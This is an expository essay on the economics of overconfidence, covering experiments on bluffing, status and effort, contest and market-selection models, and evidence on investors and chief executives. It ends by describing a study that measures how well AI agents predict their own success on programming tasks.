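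Women in the rival's role solved about as many puzzles as men but entered the competition half as often, in 37.5% of cases compared with 75%. Charness and colleagues attribute this mainly to the women's lower confidence. Staying out was not necessarily a mistake, because a rival who gets €5.50 for doing so should enter only if the chance of winning is above 55%. An evenly matched rival therefore does better by staying out.

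Exaggerating was cheap in this game. Under the payment rule for accuracy, overstating one's chances by 20 percentage points costs 40 cents on average, while a player with an even chance of winning gains €5 each time a rival stays out. Charness and colleagues calculate that someone who believes she has a 60% chance of being in the top two should say 80% to deter a rival and 20% to lure one in. On average, players shifted their statements in the right direction, but by much less than the calculations recommend.

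Persuading others doesn't require a false belief about oneself. A player who puts her chances at 60% but says 80% deters the same rivals as one who sincerely believes 80%, just as a bluff does in the evolutionary models, and she keeps an accurate view of herself for other decisions. Charness and colleagues doubt that people who understated their confidence to lure rivals in believed what they said. People in the rival's role, whose statements nobody would see, did not lower theirs.

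In the deterrence version, however, men in the rival's role put their chances at 76%, well above the 65% that men stated when there was nobody to deter. They had nothing to gain from a higher estimate. Charness and colleagues suspect that these men believed their estimates, and that competition triggers a habit of confidence that helps in more familiar situations. This habit might also explain why participants in Munich were overconfident even with nobody to persuade.

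### Status in a group

Groups often have to choose whom to follow before they know who is right. In experiments published in 2012, Cameron Anderson and colleagues found that overconfident people attained higher status. They also found evidence that wanting status can lead to overconfidence, as people prompted to want it rated themselves more highly on skills that bring status in business.

The benefit may extend beyond the laboratory. Soldà and colleagues describe a study by Murphy, Barlow and von Hippel that followed 894 high school boys over two school years. Boys who overrated their sporting ability became more popular over time. This is only a correlation, and outgoing boys might be both more boastful and better liked. Still, the result would be surprising if overconfidence worked only by fooling people, because schoolmates can see how well a boy plays. Perhaps they liked his confidence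 even though they didn't think he was as good as he claimed.

Status is also relative, so one member's rise lowers others. The group as a whole loses if it follows the most confident person when someone quieter knew better. It may not notice the loss unless it later learns what the quieter person would have done.

### When the truth comes out

In 2013, Jessica Kennedy, Anderson and Don Moore tested whether people turn against a braggart once they learn how good he really is, and found little penalty. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues later found that the penalty depends on how the person had expressed confidence. People lost standing when their results came out if they had put their confidence into words that others could check, but not if they had conveyed it through their manner. Others can easily compare "I'll get nine out of ten" with a score of five, but they have no definite prediction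 to check when someone has only spoken firmly and stood up straight.

Whether overconfidence helps someone in the long run therefore depends on how soon others find out and how they respond. Suppose overrating herself earns a consultant €100 more per job than an accurate self-image would, until a client finds out. Word then spreads, and she earns €200 less on every later job than if she had judged herself accurately from the start. The table shows her average total gain or loss from overconfidence when clients can easily check her work and when they can't.

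| Number of jobs | 5% chance of exposure per job | 50% chance of exposure per job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +€100 | +€100 |
| 3 | +€256 | −€75 |
| 10 | +€408 | −€1,401 |
| 30 | −€1,288 | −€5,400 |

With a single job, overconfidence helps the consultant no matter how easily the client can check her work, because she has left by the time he does. With repeated jobs, it stops helping her by the third if clients can easily judge her work, and much later if they can't. This fits Schwardmann and van der Weele's prediction that overconfidence will be most common where competition is fierce, success depends on persuasion and measures of ability are noisy. They mention finance, law and politics as examples.

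All the losses in the table come from the €200 penalty. If clients treated an exposed consultant no worse than an accurate one, as Kennedy and colleagues' results suggest some groups do, she would never fall behind. If Tenney and colleagues are right, she is most at risk when she must commit to something definite, such as a price, a deadline or a probability of success. Markets that record results, for example through reputation scores for AI agents, make such commitments easier to check.

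Bluffers also do better than sincere believers in repeated dealings. A consultant who knows she is exaggerating can boast to a stranger and be careful with a client who will check. If she believes her own boast, she will repeat it to both, and will probably take on a job that exposes her. Clients may partly forgive her because she was sincere, but only if they can tell an honest mistake from a lie.

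## Effort, persistence and learning from failure

The consultant's false belief earned her money by changing what her clients did. It might also have changed her own behavior, for instance by keeping her at a difficult job for longer. This motivation effect doesn't depend on other people seeing her confidence, but it benefits her only if she would otherwise have worked too little or if confidence makes her better at the work. Two economic models build on these possibilities.

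### Confidence against procrastination

In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, Bénabou and Tirole (2002) model people with weak willpower. Suppose Jonas plans to spend tomorrow on a grant application. The effort costs him the equivalent of €30, and the grant is worth €100, so today he thinks he should apply if his chance is above 30%. But tomorrow the effort will be immediate and the grant still distant, so he will count only 60% of the grant's value and start work only if he puts his chance above 50%. If he correctly puts his chance at 40%, he should apply but won't.

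An effort is worth making if its chance of success exceeds *c*/(*δV*), where *c* is the cost, *V* is the value of success and *δ* is an ordinary discount for waiting. A person with weak willpower makes it only if the chance exceeds *c*/(*βδV*), where *β* is less than 1 and is smaller the more the person favours the present.

If Jonas overrates his chances by 20 percentage points, he will apply exactly when he should. If he overrates them by more, he will also write hopeless applications. His overestimate makes up for another error and, like the other compensating errors, is the right size for only one set of stakes.

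In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people are rational, so they can't decide to think well of themselves, but they can avoid finding out the truth. Suppose Jonas's chance of success is equally likely to be 25%, 45% or 95%. The average of 55% is enough for him to work, and he gains €25 on average. If a colleague told him the true figure, he would work only when it was 95%, and would average about €22. Without that information, he also works when his chance is 25%, which loses him €5, and when it is 45%, which gains him €15. If the worst case were 12% instead, he would lose €18 there, and would do better to ask. Bénabou and Tirole prove that if one person prefers not to know, so does anyone who starts out more confident, since they have more to lose.

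People can also try to forget bad news. But someone who knows he does this can't fully trust his good memories, so he may doubt praise he deserved.

All this assumes that effort brings larger gains to able people. A student who needs only a pass may work less if she thinks she is clever. Bénabou and Tirole use this case to explain why some people play down their past successes before an exam.

### When confidence improves performance

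Jonas's confidence gets him to his desk but doesn't improve his application. In *Confidence-Enhanced Performance*, Compte and Postlewaite (2004) assume that confidence does improve performance. Their example is a lawyer who argues better when she remembers winning more of her past cases. She sometimes blames a defeat on unusual circumstances, such as the make-up of the jury, and doesn't count it when she recalls her record. She therefore overrates her chances and accepts too many cases, but her confidence also helps her win more of them.

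Suppose a lawyer would win 40% of her cases with no confidence and 60% with complete confidence, and her confidence rises in step with the win rate she remembers. She earns €1,000 for each win. To take a case, she has to give up other work, which is equally likely to be worth any amount up to €1,000.

| Defeats she leaves out | Win rate she believes | Actual win rate | Average gain per case offered |
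|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | €125 |
| 43% | 67% | 53% | €133 |
| 74% | 83% | 57% | €125 |
| All | 100% | 60% | €100 |

Compte and Postlewaite prove that some bias always helps in their model. As in the gambles against pure chance, a small error does the lawyer very little harm and a large one much more, while the bias improves her arguing in every case she takes. In this example, she does best when she believes she wins 67% of her cases. If she believes she wins more than 83%, she would do better with an accurate memory.

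Her inflated belief helps her through how she feels in court but harms her through how she chooses her cases. If she forgot every defeat but let a clerk with accurate records choose her cases, she would win 60% of them, take only those that cost her less than €600, and average €180. An inflated belief is therefore most useful to someone who doesn't have to base decisions on it.

The evidence that confidence improves performance in this way is indirect. Compte and Postlewaite cite experiments in which stress made people do worse on tests, and others in which a depressed mood made them miss contradictions in a text. They acknowledge that only about half of this research supports their assumption about memories of past success. Having an accurate view of one's record is also different from being in a bad mood.

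### Effort and results in experiments

*Looking at the Bright Side* (Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch, 2018) tested whether overconfident people work harder. Participants in Bonn tried to drag sliders on a screen to the middle of a scale without seeing the exact position. On average, they placed about 39 out of 220 correctly but thought they had placed about 108. Half of them then learned their results. Everyone could then work on up to 20 more screens of 11 sliders each, earning 5 cents per correct slider and stopping whenever they liked.

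Among participants who had not seen their results, those with a higher opinion of their accuracy worked on more screens. The correlation was modest (0.25, or 0.32 among the overconfident), and participants gave their opinions after finishing the work, so the work may have influenced what they said. Comparing the half who learned their results with the half who did not gives better evidence, because participants were assigned at random. Feedback lowered overconfident participants' opinion of themselves and made them work less, though some may have worked less simply because they were disappointed.

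It is less clear whether the extra work benefited them. At first-stage accuracy, a participant earned about 10 cents per screen but would have expected about 27. If she would have continued for 27 cents but not for 10, overconfidence led her to give up time that she valued more than the money. An employer who profits from each finished piece would gain from the extra work, and Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch point out that employers might choose not to give overconfident staff accurate feedback.

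Harder work doesn't necessarily bring better results. In *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism* (2015), Elizabeth Tenney, Jennifer Logg and Don Moore found that optimism made people persist for longer, but improved their performance less than other participants expected. Participants also recommended more optimism to someone carrying out a decision than to someone still making it. A review by Leary and Downs, which Bénabou and Tirole quote, reports that people with high self-esteem perform better after an initial failure, but may also waste effort on problems that have no solution.

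### Outworking a rival

In a contest, working harder also changes what the rival does. Suppose Vera and Will compete for a €1,200 commission, and each one's chance of winning equals their share of the total hours worked (a Tullock contest). An hour costs Will €12. Vera overrates her stamina, so she thinks an hour costs her less than it does. *Overconfidence can improve an agent's relative and absolute performance in contests* (Ludwig, Wichardt and Wickhorst, 2011) models overconfidence this way. The table shows what happens if Will knows what Vera believes and both choose the number of hours they think is best.

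| Vera's true cost per hour | Cost she believes | Vera's hours | Will's hours | Vera's average gain | Will's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €12 | €12 | 25 | 25 | €300 | €300 |
| €12 | €8 | 36 | 24 | €288 | €192 |
| €8 | €8 | 36 | 24 | €432 | €192 |
| €8 | €4 | 56.25 | 18.75 | €450 | €75 |
| €18 | €18 | 16 | 24 | €192 | €432 |
| €18 | €12 | 25 | 25 | €150 | €300 |

When Vera and Will are equally able, her overconfidence puts her well ahead of him but costs her €12, so she has a relative advantage but an absolute disadvantage. When she is the stronger competitor, her overconfidence makes Will cut his hours by almost a quarter, and she gains €18. When she is weaker, her extra effort makes him work slightly harder too, and she loses €42.

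Will works less when a rival who is already ahead pulls further away, because another hour would then do little for his chances. He works more when a rival who was behind catches up. Ludwig and colleagues find that moderate overconfidence can give both a relative and an absolute advantage. In this example, only the stronger competitor gains in absolute terms, and she stops gaining if she thinks an hour costs her less than about €1.33. As in bargaining, this commitment effect works only if her rival knows what she believes. If Will didn't know and kept working 24 hours, she would work about 61 and earn only €374.

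### When confidence leads to coasting

Vera might instead know how hard an hour of work is for her but overrate what it achieves. *How Confidence Heterogeneity Shapes Effort and Performance in Tournaments and Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2024) studies this kind of overconfidence. If Vera and Will are equally able but she thinks each of her hours counts double, she believes she is well ahead and works only about 23 hours. Will works almost 25 and is slightly more likely to win.

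In another kind of contest, the prize goes to whoever produces more, and output is ability times effort, plus luck. A moderately overconfident player works harder than an equally able rival who judges her own ability accurately, because she expects each hour of work to produce more. But a very overconfident player thinks she can hardly lose, so she works less than the rival. As her confidence grows, her effort approaches zero, and so does her payoff.

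The number of competitors matters too. In *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025), Santos-Pinto and Sekeris consider *n* equally able players who all think their effort counts *λ* times as much as it does. If the prize is *v* and an hour costs *c*, each player works

*λ*(*n* − 1)*v* / [*c*(*λ* + *n* − 1)²]

hours. Effort rises with overconfidence as long as *λ* is below *n* − 1, and falls after that. With only two players, any overconfidence reduces effort.

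If Vera and Will both think their hours count double, they each work about 22 hours instead of 25. Each still wins half the time, so each is €33 better off, but whoever wanted the work gets less of it. With five such players, each thinks that his chance of winning is fairly low and that extra hours will improve it a lot. Each works 22 hours instead of the 16 that accurate players would work. Together they spend about €1,333 competing for €1,200, and each loses €27 on average instead of gaining €48. A sixth person with accurate beliefs would stay out, because his first hour would cost him €12 and bring him only about €10.80.

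### Blaming the wrong cause

Persistence would be less risky if people quickly learned from failure how able they are. In the anagram game described earlier, Lévy-Garboua and colleagues found that players became overconfident faster than they learned their true ability. The weakest players lost confidence during the easy level, but those who struggled through it eventually felt as confident about the harder levels as they had at the start.

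The anagram players could blame only themselves or the puzzles, but in most work a poor result can have many causes. Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack show in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (2018) that someone who is certain of her own ability can learn the wrong lesson from such a result, act on it, and make her results worse.

For example, Rosa runs a design studio with an assistant, Tom. Both have a skill of 50, and the studio's monthly output is the sum of their skills if Rosa gives Tom 50 units of work. Every unit more or less than that reduces output by half a unit. Rosa starts with a correct estimate of Tom's skill but is certain that her own is 60. For simplicity, suppose that whenever output falls short of her forecast, she lowers her estimate of Tom by the whole shortfall and then gives him the amount of work that suits the new estimate.

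| Month | Rosa's estimate of Tom, and the work she gives him | Output she expects | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 110 | 100 |
| 2 | 40 | 100 | 95 |
| 3 | 35 | 95 | 92.5 |
| 4 | 32.5 | 92.5 | 91.25 |
| Eventually | 30 | 90 | 90 |

In the first month, Rosa's overconfidence only makes her forecast wrong, but it starts to do harm once she learns from the result. By the end, the studio has lost a tenth of its output, and she underrates Tom by twice as much as she overrates herself. Her forecasts are now exactly right, so each further month makes her more certain of her low opinion of him.

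Rosa would discover her mistake if she went back to giving Tom 50 units of work for one month, because she would expect an output of 80 and get 100. But she has no reason to try this, since she is sure it would lose 10 units.

The loop becomes worse the more it matters to choose the right action. If each misallocated unit of work reduced output by 0.8 units instead of 0.5, Rosa would end up giving Tom no work, and output would fall to 60. This is discouraging, because one might expect people to learn faster from large losses.

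Underrating herself would do Rosa much less harm. If she thought her skill was 40, output would exceed her forecast at first, and she would give Tom 60 units of work. That is too much, so the next month's output would disappoint her and she would lower her estimate of him. She would settle at about 57, with an output of almost 97. Her mistaken actions make results worse in both cases, and the poor results lower her opinion of Tom. This corrects her opinion if she underrates herself, because it is then too high, but an overconfident Rosa already thinks too little of him.

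The loop depends on Rosa being certain of her own skill. If she had even a slight doubt, and her results varied enough for other reasons that she tried different ways of dividing the work, she could eventually discover that she had overestimated herself.

### Partners who mislead each other

Cuimin Ba and Alice Gindin have extended this kind of model to several people who affect each other's results. Suppose Rosa now runs a shop with an equal partner, Karl. Their takings are the sum of her skill, his skill and the strength of local demand, each of which is 50. Each partner orders stock for half of the shop, and takings fall by a quarter of a unit for every point by which either misjudges demand. Rosa still thinks her skill is 60, but she judges Karl's correctly.

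If Karl is accurate about everything, Rosa ends up estimating demand at 40. She orders too little, and the shop takes in 147.5 instead of 150. She thinks Karl orders too much and blames part of the shortfall on that, so she blames less of it on demand.

If Karl also overrates himself by 10, both eventually estimate demand at 30 and the shop takes 140. Adding a second overconfident partner doubles Rosa's error about demand and quadruples the shop's loss. Karl's small orders reduce the takings, but Rosa thinks his orders are sensible, so she treats the lower takings as further evidence of weak demand. Karl makes the same mistake about her orders. They may well argue about who is the better shopkeeper, but the low takings seem to confirm their shared belief that demand is weak.

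## Traders and chief executives

Rosa and Karl can keep misjudging their shop for years because nobody takes their money when they are wrong, whereas in a financial market somebody usually does. The economists Armen Alchian, in 1950, and Milton Friedman, in 1953, argued that competition therefore weeds out people who decide badly. As *Overconfidence and Market Performance* summarises this view, irrational people earn less, and either learn better or lose their place to more rational people. If this were always true, few overconfident people would be left managing money or large companies.

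### When accurate traders end up with the money

Suppose Paula and Quentin bet every week on whether Paula's latest stock tip will succeed. Her tips succeed 60% of the time, as Quentin knows, but Paula believes the figure is 80%. Each bets all their money, dividing it between success and failure according to the probabilities they believe, so Paula puts 80% of hers on success and Quentin puts 60% of his. They then split the whole pot in proportion to what each bet on the actual outcome.

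Each successful tip raises Paula's wealth relative to Quentin's by a third, and each failed tip halves it. If they start with equal wealth and six of the first ten tips succeed, Quentin ends up with 2.8 times as much money as Paula. After a hundred weeks with sixty successes, he has about 35,000 times as much.

Betting in this way maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, and no other rule makes wealth grow faster in the long run. Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 1992 that if everybody saves at the same rate, people who follow this rule eventually own everything. But if nobody follows it, the most accurate people may not win. For example, suppose two equally cautious gamblers each have a 60% chance of winning every even-money bet they make. One knows this and stakes 10% of her wealth each time. The other thinks his chance is 69% and stakes 20%, the stake at which wealth grows fastest.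 If each wins sixty of a hundred bets, she ends up with 4.5 times her original wealth and he ends up with 7.5 times his, because his overconfidence offsets his excessive caution.

Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proves that accurate people do win if everyone is equally patient and chooses how much to save. Patience matters because people can lose their wealth by spending it as well as by betting badly. If Quentin spent 15% of his money every week and Paula spent nothing, she would eventually own almost everything despite her mistake. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, show that only patience and beliefs determine who survives in complete markets, where people can bet on every possible event. In incomplete markets, other things can matter too, such as attitudes to risk, and accurate traders may not win.

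Real markets are incomplete, so nobody can easily bet against a chief executive's judgement without also betting on everything else that affects the company. Kogan, Ross and colleagues find that, even in theory, the case for market selection holds if there is a limit to either people's resources or their relative risk aversion, but doesn't extend much further.

### How an overconfident trader can beat an accurate one

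Traders in these models are too small to affect prices, so their rivals have no reason to react to them. Kyle and Wang (1997), in *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree*, study two informed traders who are large enough to affect each other's profits. Overconfidence in this model is overprecision, meaning that a trader overestimates how accurate their information is. Each trader knows what the other believes and thinks the other is wrong.

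Suppose a share costs €100, and Lena and Marc both have a report suggesting that it is worth €120. The report is only partly reliable and should get a weight of 60%, so the best estimate of the share's value is €112. An overconfident trader gives the report a weight of 75% and arrives at €115. Every thousand shares either of them buys raises the price by €1, and both pay the final price.

If both are accurate and Marc buys 4,000 shares, the price is still €8 below the share's value. Each further share Lena buys raises the price she pays for all her shares, so she earns the most by closing half of this gap, which means buying 4,000 as well. The price rises to €108, and each earns €16,000.

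Now suppose Lena is overconfident. Whatever Marc does, she wants to buy more than before. Marc knows this and expects her to drive up the price, so he buys less, which lets her buy even more. She ends up buying 6,000 shares and he buys 3,000. The table shows what they earn when the share turns out to be worth €112.

| | Lena buys | Marc buys | Final price | Lena earns | Marc earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
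| Both accurate | 4,000 | 4,000 | €108.00 | €16,000 | €16,000 |
| Lena overconfident, Marc knows | 6,000 | 3,000 | €109.00 | €18,000 | €9,000 |
| Lena overconfident, Marc doesn't know | 5,500 | 4,000 | €109.50 | €13,750 | €10,000 |
| Both overconfident, and both know | 5,000 | 5,000 | €110.00 | €10,000 | €10,000 |

Lena earns less per share than she would if both were accurate, but she sells enough extra shares at a profit to earn more overall. This is the commitment effect again, and it gives her both an absolute and a relative advantage as long as Marc knows what she believes. The absolute advantage disappears if she overestimates the value by too much. If she believes it is €118, she earns no more than an accurate trader would, and if she believes it is €124, she earns nothing.

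Kyle and Wang also consider two investment funds that choose what kind of manager to hire. In the example, a fund earns more with an overconfident manager whether the other fund hires an accurate one (€18,000 instead of €16,000) or an overconfident one (€10,000 instead of €9,000). Both funds therefore hire overconfident managers, and each earns €10,000 instead of the €16,000 it would have earned if both had hired accurate ones. The people who sell shares to the funds benefit, because they get a price closer to what the shares are worth. In Kyle and Wang's model, this prisoner's dilemma occurs for some parameter values but not all.

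The example leaves out how dealers would adjust their prices to more aggressive trading. It also shows how much Lena's advantage depends on good information. If the report were worthless, she would lose money on every share she bought.

### The records of small investors

Most private investors, unlike Lena, make trades too small to affect a rival's decisions and rarely have information that market prices don't already reflect. *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (Barber and Odean, 2000) examined the accounts of 66,465 households at a large discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The average household replaced 75% of its share portfolio each year. The right-hand column below shows what $10,000 would have grown to at each annual return.

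| | Annual return | $10,000 after six years |
|---|---|---|
| The market | 17.9% | $26,900 |
| Average household | 16.4% | $24,900 |
| Most active households | 11.4% | $19,100 |

Bonaparte, Cooper and Sha quote Barber and Odean's finding that, before trading costs, households with a monthly turnover above 8.8% performed about as well as those that traded rarely. So most of the gap in net returns comes from costs. If it costs 3% to sell one share and buy another, the trade makes sense only if the new share does at least 3% better than the old one. An investor who overestimates her ability to pick winners will think many trades clear this threshold when they don't.

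The trades may have been poor choices even before trading costs. In *Overconfident*, Odean and Barber report that the shares investors bought did worse over the next year than the shares they sold, by more than two percentage points on average. One would expect such choices to hurt frequent traders' gross returns more than they seem to have.

These results show that frequent trading was expensive, but not why people traded. A family that sells shares to buy a house may know that it can't beat the market. Others may enjoy trading and accept the cost. Some economists have shown that a model of fully rational households can reproduce the differences between gross and net returns, and that adding irrational traders doesn't improve the fit. Overconfidence remains a possible explanation, but low net returns alone can't establish it.

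In *Boys will be Boys* (2001), Barber and Odean tested whether overconfidence leads to more trading by comparing men with women. Psychologists had found men to be more overconfident than women about subjects such as finance, so if overconfidence leads to trading, men should trade more. In over 35,000 households, men traded 45% more than women. Trading reduced men's net returns by 2.65 percentage points a year and women's by 1.72. The differences were larger among single people, whose decisions no spouse influences. Single men traded 67% more than single women, and trading reduced their net returns by 1.44 percentage points a year more.

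The theory of overconfidence predicted this pattern in advance, so the evidence is stronger than a simple correlation between trading and low returns. But Barber and Odean used sex as a stand-in for confidence, and men and women differ in other ways that could affect trading. According to UC Davis' *Overconfidence Defrauds Investors, Study Finds*, 62.5% of the men who gave information about their experience described it as good or extensive, compared with 47.8% of the women. The men may have had more experience, or may only have thought they did. They also chose riskier shares, which Barber and Odean allowed for when they compared returns. Men might also trade more because they like it more, regardless of their confidence.

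Women also lost money by trading, 1.72 points a year compared with 2.65 for men. Even if the 0.93-point difference comes entirely from men's greater overconfidence, the 1.72 points that both sexes lost still need an explanation. That could also be overconfidence, since women can be less overconfident than men and still be overconfident.

### Options held too long

Chief executives leave a different kind of record, which is when they use their stock options. Large American companies often pay their executives partly in options, which give the right to buy company shares at a fixed price, usually the price on the day of the grant. If that price is $50 and the shares rise to $90, the executive can buy a share at $50, sell it at once and keep $40. Waiting might bring him more, but it is risky because his job and much of his wealth already depend on the company. Unlike an ordinary investor, he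 can't sell the option or legally insure himself against a fall by betting against the shares. A sensible, cautious executive should therefore take the profit once it is large enough.

Malmendier and Tate (2008), in *Who makes acquisitions?*, treat a chief executive's failure to exercise stock options early as a sign of overconfidence. Their main measure covers chief executives who at least once kept an option until the year it expired, even though the share price was at least 40% above the exercise price when that year began. They chose 40% using a model of a moderately risk-averse executive with two thirds of his wealth in the company. The exact threshold hardly mattered, because the median such option entered its last year with the share price at about three and a half times the exercise price.

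A chief executive might also hold on to his options because he has good private information. To test this, Malmendier and Tate calculated what the late exercisers would have earned by exercising their options one to five years earlier and investing the proceeds in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. On average, they would have done at least as well, and probably better. Directors might have pressed them to keep their options as a signal of confidence in the company's acquisitions, but then investors should have welcomed those acquisitions. A greater taste for risk could explain late exercise, but it doesn't obviously explain why the same people preferred to pay for acquisitions in cash.

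As a check, Malmendier and Tate counted how often newspapers and magazines described each chief executive as confident or optimistic, and how often as cautious, steady or similar. Those whom the press mostly called confident also made acquisitions more readily. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.1, so they largely identify different people. A flaw in one measure therefore probably wouldn't produce the same result in the other, but the low correlation also suggests that each measures overconfidence rather poorly.

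### Buying other companies

An overconfident chief executive is likely to overrate what he can achieve with another company, which would lead him to make more acquisitions and pay too much for them. But he is also likely to overrate his own company and think that investors undervalue its shares. He may then refuse to pay with those shares and pass up even a good acquisition if his company lacks the cash. So whether he makes more acquisitions overall depends partly on how much cash his company has.

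Malmendier and Tate studied 394 large American firms from 1980 to 1994. Late exercisers, the chief executives who held options to the end, made at least one acquisition in 108 of their 662 combined years (16%). Other chief executives did so in 343 of 3,249 (11%), so the odds of an acquisition were 65% higher under a late exerciser. Wayne Huizenga, a late exerciser who ran the video rental chain Blockbuster, made seven acquisitions in seven years. J. Willard Marriott, who ran his hotel company throughout the fifteen years, was not a late exerciser and made no acquisitions. The effect was largest in firms with plenty of cash and for acquisitions outside the firm's own industry, which fits the theory, but these differences were too uncertain to prove much.

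Investors liked these acquisitions less. Over the three days around the announcement of a bid, the buyer's shares lost 0.90% relative to the market if a late exerciser ran the company, and 0.12% otherwise. The gap grew to more than 1.1 percentage points once Malmendier and Tate adjusted for the method of payment and other differences. Late exercisers made up about a tenth of all chief executives, but their bids accounted for $2.15 billion of the $4.39 billion that the buyers' shareholders lost.

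Share prices at an announcement reflect investors' expectations, which may be wrong. The buyers' loss may also be partly the sellers' gain. If a bidder believes he can raise a company's value from $1 billion to $1.5 billion, its owners may get him to pay $1.3 billion, which transfers $300 million from the buyer to the sellers. Malmendier and Tate acknowledge that an acquisition's combined effect on the two companies may be positive.

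The chief executive who made the bid bears little of the loss. Suppose he owns 1% of a company worth $5 billion and its shares fall by 0.9%. He loses $450,000, and the other shareholders lose almost $45 million. If running a larger company raises his pay by $500,000 a year, he is better off within a year. Giving him more shares wouldn't necessarily make him more careful, because he expects the acquisition to raise their value. Malmendier and Tate think independent directors who examine his projects and limits on his access to money are more likely to help.

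### More patents for the same money

Overconfident chief executives seem to do better at innovation than at deal-making. Hirshleifer, Teoh and Low (2012), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, found that from 1993 to 2003, firms led by such executives took on riskier projects and invested more in innovation. They also obtained more patents and patent citations for a given amount of research spending. These gains appeared only in innovative industries, where overconfident executives also seemed better at turning growth opportunities into value for the firm.

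*CEO Overconfidence and Innovation* reports a similar link, using the same options-based measure of overconfidence as Malmendier and Tate and the same period, 1980 to 1994. The arrival of an overconfident chief executive was associated with a 25 to 35% increase in patents, weighted by citations. A different definition of overconfidence therefore doesn't explain the contrary findings.

Innovative firms may prefer to hire confident executives. Hirshleifer and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis excluding recently hired executives, and overconfidence still predicted innovation. This makes hiring a less likely explanation but doesn't exclude it, since a firm can choose a chief executive who suits it and keep him for years. Private information is harder to dismiss as an explanation here than it is for acquisitions. An executive who knows that his laboratories are about to produce something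 valuable has good reason to hold on to his options, and patents would follow even if he weren't overconfident. Malmendier and Tate's finding that executives who exercised their options late gained nothing by waiting counts against this, but their sample was mostly from an earlier period.

Hirshleifer and colleagues suggest that managers are normally too cautious for their shareholders' good. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies and survive the failure of one, while a manager who backs a failed project may lose his job. An overconfident manager takes risks that his shareholders would want him to take, so his bias is again a compensating error. In acquisitions, they suspect, the same bias leads him to build up a group of companies that he can't control as well as he thinks.

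The difference may also arise because an acquisition involves a seller. The owners of a target company can demand a higher price from a chief executive who overrates what he will do with it. A firm doing its own research has no seller who can charge more when its chief executive overrates his chances of success.

More patents don't necessarily mean higher profits. In an earlier version of their study, Hirshleifer and colleagues found that firms with overconfident chief executives had more volatile share returns, but their sales were no lower, and neither were their profits or market value relative to assets. Together with the results on acquisitions, this suggests that shareholders lose from some of these executives' decisions, but it isn't clear that they lose overall from employing them.

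### Who gets promoted

Confident people may rise because others mistake confidence for competence, as in the experiments on status. Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor's 2008 model gives another reason, which applies even if the board looks only at results. In *Manager Attribute and CEO Selection*, managers compete to replace a retiring chief executive. An overconfident manager underestimates risk, so takes more of it, and may by luck achieve the highest payoff.

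For example, suppose ten equally able managers each run a project. They can choose a safe one that earns €10 million or a risky one that earns €20 million with a probability of 40% and loses €5 million otherwise. The risky project earns only €5 million on average, so five accurate managers choose the safe one. The other five are overconfident and choose the risky one, and each succeeds or fails independently. The board then promotes whoever earned the most. There is a 92% chance that at least one risky project succeeds, in which case an overconfident manager is promoted. Each overconfident manager therefore has an 18% chance of promotion, compared with less than 2% for each accurate manager. On average, the five risky projects together earn the company €25 million less than five safe ones would have.

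In this example, an accurate manager who wanted the job badly enough would also choose the risky project. Overconfidence helps because it removes the fear of failure that holds the others back. Whether the company suffers depends on the risks. If the risky project had a 65% chance of success, it would earn €11.25 million on average, and shareholders would want managers to choose it. An accurate manager might still refuse because a failure could end his career. A board that cares only about the company's value might therefore be right to promote someone slightly overconfident.

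*Governance, board inattention, and the appointment of overconfident CEOs* (2020) is evidence against this explanation, which predicts that the most attentive boards would promote overconfident people most often. The study found that overconfident executives were more likely to become chief executive at companies whose directors were busy or hard to remove, and it suggests that such boards may confuse luck with skill. A board would make this mistake if it considered the €20 million but not how likely it was.

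### Why the bias can last

Market selection is slow when errors are small. If Paula thought that 65% of her tips succeeded, rather than 80%, Quentin would have 1.7 times as much money as she did after a hundred weeks, instead of 35,000 times. Bad investors can also stay in the market while they fall behind. The most active households in Barber and Odean's data still earned 11.4% a year. If returns stayed the same, it would take about twelve years for their portfolios to fall to half the size of one that matched the market. Friedman himself noted that a business that makes bad decisions can survive if it receives money from outside. Households can likewise keep adding wages to their accounts, and a chief executive can keep spending shareholders' money.

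Traders also find it hard to learn from their results. Suppose overconfidence costs a trader one percentage point a year, while luck typically moves her annual return by ten points in either direction. She would need about 400 years of results before the loss was twice as large as the typical error in her average return. Her trading costs are much easier to see, but if she expects her next choices to earn them back, she has no reason to stop.

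Chief executives get even fewer chances to learn from their results. Malmendier and Tate's late exercisers made acquisitions in only about one year out of six. Each acquisition can take years to succeed or fail, and by then the economy may have changed or a successor may be in charge. Innovation is no easier to learn from because, as Guo, Huang and Lu point out, its feedback is ambiguous and delayed. Like Rosa with her assistant, an executive who is sure of his own ability can always blame someone or something else for a disappointing result.

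## AI agents choosing which work to accept

Researchers can offer an AI agent (a language model that can carry out tasks such as running commands and editing files) hundreds of jobs in an afternoon and check every result automatically, whereas a chief executive may wait years to find out whether an acquisition was a mistake. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) did this in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* with models that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic released between 2024 and late 2025.

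The agents have no rivals, and a job pays the same however highly an agent rates itself, so there is no commitment effect. As in the gambles against pure chance, overestimation can only make an agent accept work it should refuse, unless the overestimation offsets some other fault.

In the first experiment, each model read 1,140 short Python programming tasks and stated its chance of solving each one. It then wrote the programs in separate conversations. Barkan and colleagues warned the models that a wrong prediction of success could lead to a very costly mistake. They switched off private reasoning in the models that have it, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before estimating its chances.

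Every model predicted more successes than it achieved. Anthropic's more capable Claude models overestimated less than its weaker ones, but Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's GPT models showed no such trend. Most models did better than guessing at telling which tasks they would solve. The usual measure of this ability, AUROC, is the chance that a model gives a higher estimate to a random task it solves than to a random task it fails, so guessing scores 0.5. The more capable Claude models also scored higher on this measure, although most Claude models scored lower than several Llama and GPT models.

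### Nine contracts

In the second experiment, the model works as a contractor. It receives nine offers in a row, each for one programming task. A correct program earns $1 and an incorrect one costs $1. The model states its chance of success and then accepts or declines. If it accepts, it writes the program and sees the result, which stays in the conversation during later offers.

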